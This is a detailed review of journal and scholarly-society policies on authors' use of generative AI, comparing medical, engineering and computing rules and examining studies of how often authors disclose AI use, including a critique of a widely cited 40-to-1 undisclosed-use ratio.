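Audits also cannot show whether authors read the policy. Many authors probably first think about it when a submission form asks them about AI, and auditors who read only public pages never see those forms. Yin and colleagues and Kelly and colleagues both acknowledge this limit. A journal might ask every author about AI without having a public policy, or publish a detailed policy and never ask.

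Giusti and colleagues sometimes found contradictions between sections of the same journal's website, which leave an author to guess which version the editor will apply. They emailed six journals whose policies were unclear or inconsistent, and two replied. They recorded policies that remained unclear as "Not Declared".

The audits are also out of date, because all of them predate the policy rewrites of August to December 2026. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting data in April. Elsevier rewrote its rules in June and the JAMA Network in August, and Springer Nature and Oxford University Press changed theirs on September 10, one day after Kelly and colleagues published. By that date, at least 12 of the 32 journals in the newest audit had new rules.

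The older specialty audits are more out of date. Springer Nature, Elsevier, Oxford and the American Medical Association published 40 of the 100 neurology journals, and the first three published 46 of the endocrinology journals. Individual journals' policies can also change a great deal. Ganjavi and colleagues found no AI guidance at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* in October 2023. By November 2026, the journal required an AI disclosure statement in every published paper, as Jackson and colleagues announced.

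The new rules will also be harder to code. Elsevier now lets authors use AI to generate a flow chart but not a microscope image, so auditors can no longer record a yes or no for whether it allows AI images. They will need a separate question for each kind of image. They could also publish the policy sentence they based each code on and the date they read it, so that readers can judge whether a journal's rule changed or coders interpreted the same rule differently.

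## How do engineering and computing journals differ?

Engineering and computing societies agree with medical journals that an AI tool cannot be an author, but their rules on AI-generated text vary more. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) rejects papers in which AI drafted substantive text. IEEE, the society for electrical and electronics engineers, accepts such text if authors disclose it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) also accepts it and by June 2026 had stopped requiring disclosure.

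These societies and the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) publish their own journals and the proceedings of many conferences. Conferences matter more in these fields than in medicine. Computing researchers publish much of their best work at them, and each conference's organizers can add their own rules.

### Authorship without ICMJE

ACM (2023) requires every author to be an identifiable human being who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the content. It gives ChatGPT as an example of a tool that cannot be an author. ACM, a member of COPE, approved this policy on April 20, 2023, and based it partly on COPE's definition of authorship. ASME also refuses any submission that lists AI as an author or co-author.

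IEEE excludes AI authors less directly. Its *Ethical Requirements* defines authors as "individuals" who made a significant intellectual contribution, helped draft or review the article, and approved the final version. These criteria resemble ICMJE's first three. They omit accountability, the main reason medical editors give for excluding AI, although IEEE adds that co-authors remain responsible for work published under their names. The Reliability and Maintainability Symposium (RAMS) is explicit with its own authors, and its *IEEE Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Manuscript Preparation* states that no AI system may be an author.

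In a March 2024 magazine article, ASCE (2024) argued that claiming authorship of AI-generated text could be plagiarism, because the engineer presents content from another source as their own. The society's code of ethics lets engineers take credit only for work they personally completed. H. Holden Thorp made a similar argument at *Science* in 2023. Disclosure weakens both arguments, because an author who discloses AI-generated text is no longer presenting it as their own.

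### Editing and drafting

IEEE only recommends that authors disclose using AI for language editing. Its *Submission and Peer Review Policies* requires authors who include AI-generated text, figures, images or code to name the AI system in the acknowledgments, identify the sections that contain its output and briefly explain how heavily they relied on it. It describes editing and grammar correction as "common practice", for which disclosure is "not required, but recommended". *Submission Policies* uses the same wording for conference papers. Neither page is dated, but IEEE PES (2025), the society's power and energy branch, restated the rule on December 8, 2025.

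IEEE does not say where editing ends. An author who has a chatbot restructure every sentence could reasonably call this editing and not mention it, whereas Elsevier would require a declaration. RAMS counts improvements to tone as editing. It also lets authors use AI to check their equations and calculations without having to disclose this, if they verify the output.

IEEE's societies can set stricter rules than IEEE itself. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Policy on Using Large Language Models (LLMs)* forbids authors to produce any section entirely with an LLM or to generate most of a manuscript with one. Authors may still use LLMs to improve their language, speed up coding, find related work and get feedback on ideas.

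ASME, by contrast, lets authors use AI to edit, polish or translate their own text but requires them to report it. It exempts only simple spell-checkers that follow fixed rules, so a grammar checker built on a language model counts as an AI tool. In the acknowledgments, authors must give each tool's name, version, manufacturer, dates of use and means of access, identify the portions of the manuscript it affected, and confirm that they take responsibility.

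ASME does not allow AI to produce substantive portions of a paper, even with disclosure. The ban covers drafting text, creating data, making observations from data, conducting analysis and drawing conclusions. ASME makes the final decision on whether a contribution was substantive. Its statement is undated but had been published by March 2025. Whether the ban still applies as of December 2026 is unconfirmed.

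One ASME conference has an even stricter rule. ASME IMECE India's *Authorship and AI Tools* prohibits authors from using generative AI even to edit an ASME publication, and adds that ASME is still investigating how to incorporate it safely. This notice is also undated. It probably predates the fuller statement, because that statement sets out the conditions ASME was still investigating in the notice, but an author submitting to the conference would be wise to ask whether the ban still applies.

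ACM has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2023 policy required authors to fully disclose generated content, except when they used basic spelling, grammar and translation tools. ACM promised to update the policy as the distinction between these tools and generative AI blurred. The new version no longer makes that distinction, and ACM "no longer requires the disclosure" of AI help with writing, as quoted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, the rules for ACM's 2027 symposium on computer science education. All named authors remain accountable for any problem in the paper, whatever its source.

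The change was in place by June 9, 2026, when a general co-chair of ACM's 2027 conference on recommender systems welcomed it in *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026). The co-chair argues that a statement such as "We used ChatGPT to improve the writing" gives readers almost no information, because the tool might have removed typos, rewritten every sentence or invented a citation. Authors may also not know when AI was involved, because it is now built into search engines, spreadsheets and reference managers. The co-chair would drop special disclosure even for AI-written code and ask instead for research logs that let others inspect how a result was produced. The post ends with a disclosure that an AI wrote most of it.

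This is a good argument against vague disclosures, but it's less persuasive against the kind IEEE requires, which identifies the section and the extent of use. ACM's distinction between writing and research is hard to apply to a discussion section. If an LLM is given two readmission rates and writes "home visits reduced readmissions", that sentence is also a conclusion. ACM requires disclosure of AI use that is "directly relevant to the conclusions", so authors should probably report this use, but they could sincerely regard it as help with writing.

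ACM's conferences don't all describe its policy in the same way. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced new rules on October 15 for ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The conference banned LLM-generated text in 2026. For 2027, it allows generated content but requires authors to disclose substantive uses, such as generating ideas. The organizers say the change brings the conference closer to ACM's policy, but the new rules resemble the 2023 version of that policy more than the current one. The organizers may have worked from the old text or deliberately kept a stricter rule.

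ASCE asks journal authors to disclose whether they used AI tools in creating or preparing a manuscript, and it may ask for further details. This leaves authors to judge whether a grammar check counts and how much detail to give.

### Images and research use

ASME bars authors from creating images or video with AI, and from using AI to process or change their own images. Unlike Elsevier and the JAMA Network, it makes no exception for images that are part of the research. It also defines AI tools to include any machine learning. Read literally, the rule would stop an engineer from publishing a photograph of a bridge with cracks outlined by their own machine-learning software. ASME probably did not intend this, because the same statement allows authors to use AI in their research and sets out how to report newly developed algorithms.

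Copyright seems to be one reason for the ban. ASME rejects AI-created material that cannot be copyrighted and requires authors to hold a license that allows commercial redistribution of anything an AI tool created or modified. ASME IMECE India attributes its own ban to "unresolved issues around copyright, attribution, and use."

IEEE allows AI-generated images with disclosure, and its AI rule does not distinguish between a schematic drawing and a photograph of a test specimen. However, IEEE separately tells authors to avoid fabrication, falsification and image manipulation, so presenting a generated photograph as a real fracture would break those rules even with the tool disclosed in the acknowledgments.

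When authors use AI in the study itself, ACM and ASME both ask them to describe it in the Methods. ACM's list, as SIGCSE TS quotes it, covers experimental design, data collection, coding, simulations, analysis and testing, as well as any code, datasets, charts or figures that bear directly on the conclusions. ASME also requires authors who used an LLM to give their prompts in the order they submitted them, evaluate the tool's performance and report how they handled bias and missing data. They must also assess how the tool performed for vulnerable groups and, where applicable, describe the ethics review. These requirements suit clinical studies better than engineering ones, which suggests that ASME adapted them from medical guidance, though ASME does not say so in its statement.

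Under ASME's research rules, authors may use AI to write statistics code if they report it, but AI may not conduct the analysis. This probably means that a person must run the code, check it and interpret the results.

| Society | Language editing | AI-drafted text | AI-made images | Research use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE, restated December 2025 | Disclosure recommended | Disclose in acknowledgments | Disclose in acknowledgments | Disclose generated code in acknowledgments |
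| ASME, as of March 2025 | Disclose in acknowledgments | Barred | Barred | Describe in Methods and evaluate the tool |
| ACM, as of June 2026 | No disclosure | No disclosure | Describe in Methods if they bear directly on the conclusions | Describe in Methods |

### What computing researchers want disclosed

ACM no longer requires disclosure of AI use in writing but still requires it for research, which roughly matches what computing researchers want. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, August 2026) compared conference policies, researchers' opinions and authors' disclosure statements.

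They first examined the policies of 65 leading computing conferences, in January 2026 and again from May 18 to 20. Thirty-five had rules on disclosing AI use, and 29 of those borrowed closely from a society's policy. Twenty-one conferences linked to, mentioned or quoted ACM's policy, so one decision by ACM can affect a large part of the field. However, copied wording can become outdated when a society revises its policy. The paper's example of a conference policy, from ACM's conference on computer networks, still quotes the 2023 wording, which requires authors to fully disclose generated content.

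ACM has made a major change by removing its disclosure requirement for writing, and IEEE asks authors to identify the system, the sections and the level of use. Mohapatra and Pruthi therefore go too far in calling the societies' revisions since 2023 minor and in saying that none of the societies specifies which details a disclosure must contain. Their underlying complaint is fairer, since an author could meet IEEE's requirements with a very uninformative sentence.

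In the second part of the study, 109 computing researchers rated how necessary it was to disclose AI use in each of 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). They rated each task three times: with no information about human involvement, with the author doing most of the work and checking the AI closely, and with the AI doing most of the work under loose supervision.

The average rating was 2.95, near the middle of the scale. Generating synthetic data scored highest, at 4.02, and proposing new hypotheses scored 3.54. Editing for readability, formatting references and suggesting a title all scored below 2.5. In a statistical model that adjusted for some people giving higher ratings in general, low human involvement raised the rating by about half a point and high involvement lowered it by slightly less.

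Mohapatra and Pruthi then collected 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences. Statements appeared in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, and in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The researchers used an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the statements and label their contents, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on samples of 100.

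Several differences between the conferences make it hard to use the two rates to compare authors' honesty or the two policies. EMNLP's figure covers only accepted papers, while ICLR's includes rejected and withdrawn ones. ICLR encouraged authors to disclose AI use in a separate section of the manuscript, while EMNLP let them disclose it in the text or in a submission checklist. Authors at the two conferences may also have used AI at different rates.

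| Task | Need for disclosure, 1 to 5 | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors therefore mostly disclose editing, which researchers rated among the uses that least need disclosure. This doesn't show that they hide other uses, because many more papers involve AI editing than synthetic data, and editing would dominate the statements even if everyone disclosed everything. Measuring concealment would require data on how many authors used AI for each task, which the statements don't provide. Mohapatra and Pruthi acknowledge that uses such as polishing text may be more common and seem more acceptable.

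The mismatch in what the statements contain is stronger evidence, because any author could include the missing details. In the survey, 71% of respondents wanted authors to declare that they take responsibility for the work, but only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements did so. Some authors may have thought the declaration unnecessary because conference rules already hold them responsible. Almost half of ICLR statements said what AI was not used for, which respondents considered the least necessary detail. Most respondents wanted a few sentences or a short paragraph, but 91% of EMNLP statements had only one or two sentences.

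Longer statements can be uninformative too. The same three-paragraph disclosure appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. In it, authors stated that they had used AI to polish the language but not for the ideas or experiments, and they accepted full responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that shared authorship did not explain the copies. An AI text detector flagged the statement as AI-generated, so many authors may have asked a chatbot for a disclosure or copied one from a shared source. The statement may be true of some of these papers, but readers cannot tell which.

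The survey's respondents came through professional networks, mailing lists and departments, and people with strong views on disclosure were probably more likely to take part. Ratings varied a lot between individuals. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making disclosure mandatory only for synthetic data, theoretical models and new hypotheses, and optional for editing. This fits the respondents' average ratings, but a medical editor might reasonably require disclosure for translation or data cleaning too, since an error in either can change what a clinical paper reports.

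### A medical-device paper under five rules

A paper can fall within both medicine and engineering. Suppose an engineer and an anesthesiologist develop a pump that slows a patient's painkiller infusion when a sensor detects shallow breathing. They test it on 40 patients and write up the results. An LLM polishes their prose, drafts the introduction from their notes, and writes the code that compares breathing rates with and without the device. An image generator draws a schematic of the sensor, tubing and pump.

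The table shows how each body's general rules apply to this paper, assuming that the authors check all the output and that the polishing changes the structure of some sentences.

| Use | ICMJE, January 2026 | JAMA Network, August 2026 | Elsevier, June 2026 | IEEE, December 2025 | ASME, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished prose | Disclose | Disclose, since it goes beyond grammar | Disclose | Disclosure recommended | Disclose |
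| Drafted introduction | Disclose; the editor weighs the use in context | Disclose | Disclose; the authors must make a genuine intellectual contribution | Disclose and identify the section | Barred |
| Analysis code | Describe in Methods | Describe in Methods | Describe in Methods | Disclose in acknowledgments if the code is in the article | Describe in Methods and evaluate the tool |
| Schematic | Disclose | Barred if it counts as a clinical illustration | Disclose in the caption and declaration | Disclose in acknowledgments | Barred |

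The team could submit the paper to an Elsevier or IEEE journal if they included suitable disclosures. For ASME, they would have to write the introduction and draw the schematic themselves. JAMA might also require them to redraw the schematic, depending on whether its editors consider a drawing of a device a clinical illustration.

IEEE's rule covers AI-generated code "in an article", but most medical papers describe the analysis without printing the code. The authors could conclude that they need not disclose AI-generated analysis code, even though an error in it could make a dangerous pump look safe. They would do better to describe the code in the Methods anyway. IEEE's position on the introduction is also less certain than the table suggests, because the IEEE Signal Processing Society would not allow an LLM to produce the whole section.

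Under ACM's current policy, the authors would have to describe the code but would not have to disclose the polishing or the drafted introduction. It is less clear whether they would have to disclose the schematic. SIGCSE TS quotes ACM as requiring disclosure of figures that are directly relevant to the conclusions, and the schematic only shows how the pump works.

### Why do the rules differ?

None of these bodies has explained why its rules differ from those in other fields, so the explanations that follow are inferences from the rules.

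Many medical journals follow the wording of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its influence probably helps explain why medical journals so consistently require disclosure of AI use and have research use reported in the Methods. It explains less about what journals permit, because audits found medical journals divided over generated text and images despite the shared guidance. Engineering societies have no such committee but also agree on AI authorship, partly because they read the same editors' guidance.

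ACM's policy is a partial substitute for ICMJE in computing, and some researchers now want broader common principles. *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* (Zerbato, 2026), published on November 10, is open for researchers to sign and covers fields from software engineering to data science. Its central idea is "epistemic control", which means that researchers keep the understanding and judgment they need to direct and assess their own work. The declaration isn't binding on conferences, just as ICMJE isn't binding on journals, but ICMJE has the advantage that many journals have already built its text into their instructions.

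Danger alone does not determine how strict a journal's AI rules are. Risk to patients could help explain caution in medicine, and WAME raised a similar concern in 2023, but engineering errors can also kill people. A policy statement that ASCE (2024) adopted on July 18 says that AI cannot replace the professional judgment of a licensed engineer, and cites the protection of public health, safety and welfare. ASME does not let AI develop substantive content for its technical standards. Yet for research papers, JAMA allows the AI-drafted introduction and ASME rejects it. Risk may still explain part of ACM's leniency, since an error in a typical computing paper is less likely to injure anyone directly.

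The use of images as evidence explains Elsevier's rules better than it explains differences between fields. Medical papers use scans and tissue slides as evidence, but materials engineers use micrographs of fractured metal in the same way. ASME also bars AI-made schematics, which are not evidence, so that part of its ban more likely comes from its concern with copyright.

In computing, a paper's main contribution may be a new algorithm or program, which the prose mainly explains. This makes it easier to defend ACM's decision to require details about code but not about writing. In medicine, a small change of wording can make an association sound like a treatment effect, so the prose may need closer scrutiny. The contrast has exceptions, because much computing research also depends on careful interpretation.

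The difference between ACM and IEEE is also recent. *Generative AI Policies under the Microscope* (2024) scored society and conference policies for leniency, with a maximum of 5 for almost unrestricted use without reporting. ACM and IEEE both received a 4 for their author rules, which allowed most uses with detailed reporting. ACM has since stopped requiring authors to report using AI for writing, but IEEE has not. This looks more like a choice by one society than a settled difference between computing and engineering.

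Computing rules change more easily because conference organizers issue new instructions for every meeting. This let Jacobs and colleagues replace a ban with a disclosure rule within a year. Organizers must also process thousands of papers by fixed dates, so they have less time than a journal editor to ask authors what a vague statement means.

Some computing conferences have become stricter about position papers. According to *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right*, the machine learning conference NeurIPS required papers in its 2026 position paper track to be substantially human-written, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar changes. Position papers are easy to generate in large numbers, and the JAMA Network bars AI drafting of opinion articles and letters for much the same reason. The type of article seems to matter more than the field for these restrictions.

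### Publisher or discipline?

Differences between medical and engineering journals depend partly on who publishes them. Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley publish journals in both fields under company-wide AI policies, so a civil engineer and a cardiologist who submit to Elsevier journals start from the same rules on grammar, code and images. IEEE, ASME and ACM write their own policies, which differ from those of both the commercial publishers and medical journals.

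A publisher's AI rules can spread to a society, as Elsevier's did to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The society lets authors use AI to improve readability if they disclose it, bars AI-made images unless they are part of the research design, and links to Elsevier's policy for details. Its image rule matches the ban that Elsevier had in April 2025. Elsevier has since allowed explanatory images, so the linked policy is now more lenient on images than the society's own page.

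Smaller engineering journals can be as strict as medical ones. The journal of the South African Institution of Civil Engineering (SAICE) bars authors from using AI to draft sections, summarize literature, write interpretations, or generate figures, diagrams or illustrations. Authors must declare any other use, and the journal publishes the declaration with the article. Its rules on drafting and images resemble ASME's, and Elsevier also publishes declarations.

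These examples suggest that a journal's publisher often predicts its AI policy better than its discipline does, but there are too few of them to measure either effect. An audit could separate the two by sampling medical and engineering journals from each large publisher, along with journals that societies publish themselves. If Elsevier's engineering journals had the same rules as its medical ones, while ASME's and IEEE's rules differed, the publisher would be a better explanation than the discipline.

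## Do the policies change what authors do?

An AI policy could lead authors who use AI to disclose it, or it could change how much AI they use. Researchers have studied disclosure by counting authors' answers on submission forms and statements in published articles. They have estimated AI use from changes in vocabulary because they cannot observe it directly. Authors disclose AI use in a small but growing share of papers, and no study so far shows that a journal's policy reduces how much AI its authors use.

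### What authors declare when they submit

JAMA published two studies of submission forms in January 2026. The first covers the JAMA Network, whose journals began asking authors in August 2023 whether they had used AI to create or edit the manuscript. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, a conference abstract by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reported on 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 of these journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in 2,257 of them (2.7%).

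According to a news report reposted as Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), the final study ran to October 31, 2025, and covered more than 105,000 manuscripts. Authors declared AI use in 3.3% of them, with the rate rising from 1.71% at the start of the period to 5.97% at the end.

Of the declared uses, 67.7% were for correcting or refining language, 7.3% for developing statistical models, 6.3% for other data analysis, 5.5% for drafting, and 4.3% for searching or evaluating the literature. The conference abstract had reported a lower figure for language (50.0%) and a higher one for drafting (8.2%). Perlis and colleagues used an LLM to sort the answers for the abstract, which may explain some of the difference.

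Opinion articles and letters were more likely than research articles to include a declaration of AI use. The odds were 1.78 times as high for Viewpoints, a type of opinion article, and 1.72 times as high for letters. The JAMA Network barred AI drafting of both in August 2026.

The second study covers 49 BMJ journals, where the publisher made disclosure mandatory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, including Sara Schroter of BMJ, examined 25,114 research manuscripts submitted between April 8 and November 6, 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of them (5.7%), and the monthly rate rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October.

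Of the authors who disclosed AI use, 87% had used it to improve their writing. Far fewer mentioned translation (7.5%), generating data and output (6.1%), literature searches (3.4%) or writing code (1.0%). Chatbots were the most common tools, at 56.7%, but 31.4% of the disclosures did not name a specific tool.

The abstract of the BMJ study reports that disclosure was highest in Europe, at 31.0%. This figure must be Europe's share of all disclosures, because a 31.0% disclosure rate would mean more than 2,000 disclosures from Europe alone, and the study found only 1,431 in total. The rate among European submissions was therefore about 6.8%.

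BMJ's authors disclosed AI use in 2024 at a rate that JAMA's authors reached only in late 2025. Different disclosure thresholds may explain part of the gap. Unlike JAMA, BMJ states no exemption for grammar checks, and 12.7% of its disclosing authors named writing assistants, mainly Grammarly. The two publishers' manuscripts also differ in their mix of countries and article types, so the gap is weak evidence about which authors are more honest.

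Both research teams think that authors underreport their use of AI. Roy Perlis, who edits JAMA's AI channel, called it "absolutely underreported". The main evidence is that surveys find much higher use than authors disclose, between 28% and 76% according to *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), a notice from the European Association of Science Editors. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because surveys usually ask researchers whether they use AI in their work, while a submission form asks about one manuscript. A researcher who used a chatbot for one paper out of five would answer yes to the survey and could truthfully answer no on four of the five forms.

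A fairer test checks the same manuscripts for both AI text and a disclosure. Briefly's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* reports that one such study, using a detector, found that less than 25% of authors disclosed AI use even though disclosure was mandatory.

### What readers see in published articles

Disclosure statements in published articles are generally rarer than declarations on forms. In *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026) found disclosure statements in 51 (2.5%) of 2,046 research articles that leading medical education journals published in the first half of 2025.

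Even that figure overstates how many authors disclosed using AI to help with writing. In at least four of the 51 statements, the authors said they had not used AI, and another 12 statements described software that transcribed interviews. Only 28 mentioned editing and three mentioned drafting, together at most 1.5% of the articles.

The statements were short, averaging 43 words, and often vague. In one, the authors said only that they used a tool to enhance the manuscript "for methodology, clarity, and style". Thirteen included a declaration that the authors took responsibility for the content. Ten of these were in a dedicated AI section and none were in the Methods, which suggests that authors copy the declaration from a publisher's template when there is one.

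Disclosures were rarer still in *JAMA Network Open*. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles published there from January 2022 to March 2025 and found 15 (0.2%) that disclosed LLM help with writing. An AI text detector flagged 195 of the articles as containing AI-generated text, and only six of those disclosed it. The detector is imperfect. It flagged up to 2.2% of articles in any month before chatbots became popular, and it did not flag nine of the 15 articles that disclosed LLM use.

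The rate was higher in one ophthalmology journal. *Lexical Diffusion* reports that 28 of 633 research articles published between January 2024 and May 2026 (4.4%) disclosed AI help with writing.

The most widely quoted estimate of how many papers disclose AI use is also the lowest, at 0.1%. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched the full texts of 75,172 papers published since 2023 in high-ranking journals from all fields. They used a list of keywords to find possible disclosures, then used an LLM to identify those that described help with writing. They found such statements in only 76 papers.

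This figure is very low partly because more than half of the 75,172 papers came from 2023, when hardly anyone disclosed AI use. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025.

Another reason is that about two-thirds of the full texts He and Bu could download came from journals in which more than 75% of articles are free to read. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) used a random sample of engineering articles that also included subscription journals. The share of articles disclosing AI writing help rose from 1.1% in 2024 to 3.7% in 2025. Elsevier published 79 of the 98 articles with a disclosure. Cokyasar thinks He and Bu's sample probably missed many such articles because much of what Elsevier publishes requires a subscription.

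| Study | What the researchers counted | Period | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Submissions to 49 BMJ journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| Perlis and colleagues | Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals | August 2023 to October 2025 | 3.3% |
| *Lexical Diffusion* | Articles in one ophthalmology journal | January 2024 to May 2026 | 4.4% |
| Cokyasar | Engineering articles | 2025 | 3.7% |
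| Ans and colleagues | Medical education articles | January to June 2025 | 2.5%, including statements of non-use |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | Articles in *JAMA Network Open* | January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% |
| He and Bu | Articles in high-ranking journals, all fields | January 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% |

Disclosure is rising wherever researchers have tracked it over time. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) repeated an earlier search of Web of Science, a large journal index. The number of papers with a visible disclosure had grown from 1,221 in August 2024 to 4,647 a year later, still a tiny number for an index that adds about 2.6 million articles a year.

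### Why forms and articles give different rates

*JAMA Network Open* appears in both kinds of study. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of the manuscripts they submitted to it between September 2023 and May 2025, the highest rate of the 13 journals in the abstract, but only 0.2% of its published articles disclosed LLM help with writing. Some of the published articles predate ChatGPT, but even if all 15 disclosures were in the most recent third of the articles, the rate there would be only about 0.6%.

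Every author has to answer the question about AI use on the form to submit a paper. Authors add a statement to the article only if they remember the rule and decide that it applies to them. Some may also think that telling the editor on the form was enough.

The forms also cover more uses. JAMA's figures include statistical modeling and literature searches, while Wolfrath and colleagues counted only help with drafting or editing the text. They searched for the names of LLMs, so they would have missed an author who thanked "an AI tool" or Grammarly.

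Many manuscripts in the form studies never appeared in the journals that received them. At the JAMA Network, declared AI use was more common among manuscripts that were rejected or withdrawn before review than among those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. Weaker manuscripts may involve more AI, so this difference doesn't show that editors penalized disclosure. Still, disclosures will be less common in published articles than in submissions, even if every author repeats the declaration in print.

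Publication also takes time, so an article that appeared in March 2025 may have been submitted in mid-2024, when fewer authors declared AI use. Because declaration rates are rising, the rate among published articles will usually be lower than the rate among submissions from the same month.

Neither form data nor published articles give the true rate of AI use, but because of these differences, form data are better for studying what authors will tell an editor, and published articles for studying what readers learn.

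### How He and Bu compared journals with and without policies

He and Bu's main question was whether AI use grew more slowly in journals that had an AI policy. They started with 5,114 journals, all ranked in the top quarter of their field by citations. In January 2025 they collected each journal's rules on how authors may use AI in writing, and two LLMs helped sort them:

- 3,556 journals allowed AI and required disclosure.
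- 1,529 had no rule that the researchers could identify.
- 27 prohibited AI.
- 2 allowed it without requiring disclosure.

He and Bu counted journals whose rules covered only images or peer reviewers as having no policy. Because few journals prohibited AI or allowed it freely, they combined the categories into journals with a policy (about 70%) and journals without one. When they collected the policies again in October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of which had previously had no policy.

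They then gathered the abstracts of 5,235,012 papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. To estimate AI use, they adapted a method from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. The method relies on LLMs using certain words more often than human writers do.

The method treats a large collection of texts as a mixture. If α is the share of texts that an LLM wrote or substantially changed, then for any word:

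observed frequency = (1 − α) × frequency in human texts + α × frequency in LLM texts

Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human-written abstracts and 11% of LLM-written ones. If it appears in 2.7% of a given month's abstracts, then α, the share written by LLMs, is 1.7 divided by 10, or 17%. An estimate from one word would be very unreliable, so the method combines many words and finds the α that makes their observed frequencies most likely. For these words, He and Bu used adjectives. The result describes the whole collection and can't identify which abstracts involved AI.

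He and Bu calculated this estimate for each month and compared how fast it grew in the two groups. It rose sharply in both from 2023. Average monthly growth on a logarithmic scale was 0.042 (roughly 4%) in journals with a policy and 0.059 (roughly 6%) in those without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.72). They also found no significant difference within individual fields, including the health sciences.

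This result is weaker than the sample of 5.2 million papers might suggest, because the test compares monthly values and each group has only a few dozen. If the difference between the two averages were real, AI use would multiply by about 2.7 over two years in journals with a policy and by about 4.1 in the others. But the two curves rise in parallel, so the gap is more likely due to chance, especially since small changes look large in the early months, when the estimates were low. The test could still easily miss a moderate effect.

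Three other ways of measuring AI use gave similar trends. Two used word frequencies and correlated closely with the main estimate over time (0.94 and 0.98). A commercial AI text detector, which He and Bu tried on 30 abstracts a month, correlated less closely (0.66). These checks support the conclusion that AI use rose but don't confirm its exact level, since two measures can rise together even if one is always twice as high as the other.

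### What does the ratio of 40 to 1 count?

The study's best-known result depends on the level of its AI-content estimate. He and Bu divided their estimate for the first quarter of 2025 by the disclosure rate and got about 40. Since the disclosure rate was 0.43%, the estimate must have been about 17%. They interpret the ratio as one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use. The press repeated this interpretation. For example, Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported that AI use is disclosed in only one in 40 papers suspected of it.

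That reading is correct only if the 17% is a share of papers, which is doubtful. He and Bu borrowed their method from Liang and colleagues. The method works on whole documents or single sentences, and Liang and colleagues' main results are shares of sentences. He and Bu describe their figure as the "estimated probability of AI content presence across all samples" without saying whether a sample is an abstract or a sentence.

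The ratio of papers with AI text to papers with a disclosure can vary widely depending on how the AI text is distributed. If an LLM were responsible for 17% of the sentences in 1,000 ten-sentence abstracts, those 1,700 sentences could be all the sentences in 170 abstracts or two sentences in each of 850. About four of the 1,000 papers would disclose AI use, so the ratio would be about 40 to 1 in the first case and about 200 to 1 in the second.

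If the 17% is a share of abstracts, the ratio still leaves out papers whose authors used an LLM only in the main text, and there could be many of them. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that 77% of open-access biomedical papers from 2025 had signs of LLM help somewhere in the text, but only 36% of random 255-word passages from the same papers did. The full-text figure can be higher because a longer text gives authors more chances to use an LLM.

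Estimates also depend on how AI use is defined. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* used a detector and found at least one passage classified as AI-written in 12.4% of papers published in 2025 by 13 major journals. An author who had an LLM polish a few sentences might count in the 77% but not in the 12.4%.

The disclosure rate is also uncertain. He and Bu had only 4,513 full texts from 2025, so their 0.43% disclosure rate represents at most about 19 papers. Their sample also probably underrepresents Elsevier. If 3.7% of papers disclosed AI use, as in Cokyasar's engineering sample for 2025, the same 17% would give a ratio of less than 5 to 1. If 77% of papers involved AI and 0.43% disclosed it, the ratio would be about 180 to 1. Neither ratio is a better estimate than 40 to 1, because each combines different groups of papers, but the range is too wide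 to treat 40 to 1 as a count of undeclared papers.

An undeclared paper does not necessarily break a rule. About 30% of the journals had no policy when He and Bu first checked. Some authors used AI in ways their journal exempted, and others may have told the editor in a form or cover letter that readers never see. The ratio is good evidence that readers rarely learn about AI use from the article, but it doesn't show how many authors broke their journal's rules.

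### Did the policies fail?

He and Bu conclude that current policies have "largely failed to promote transparency or restrain AI adoption", but their comparison of journals tests only whether the policies restrain adoption.

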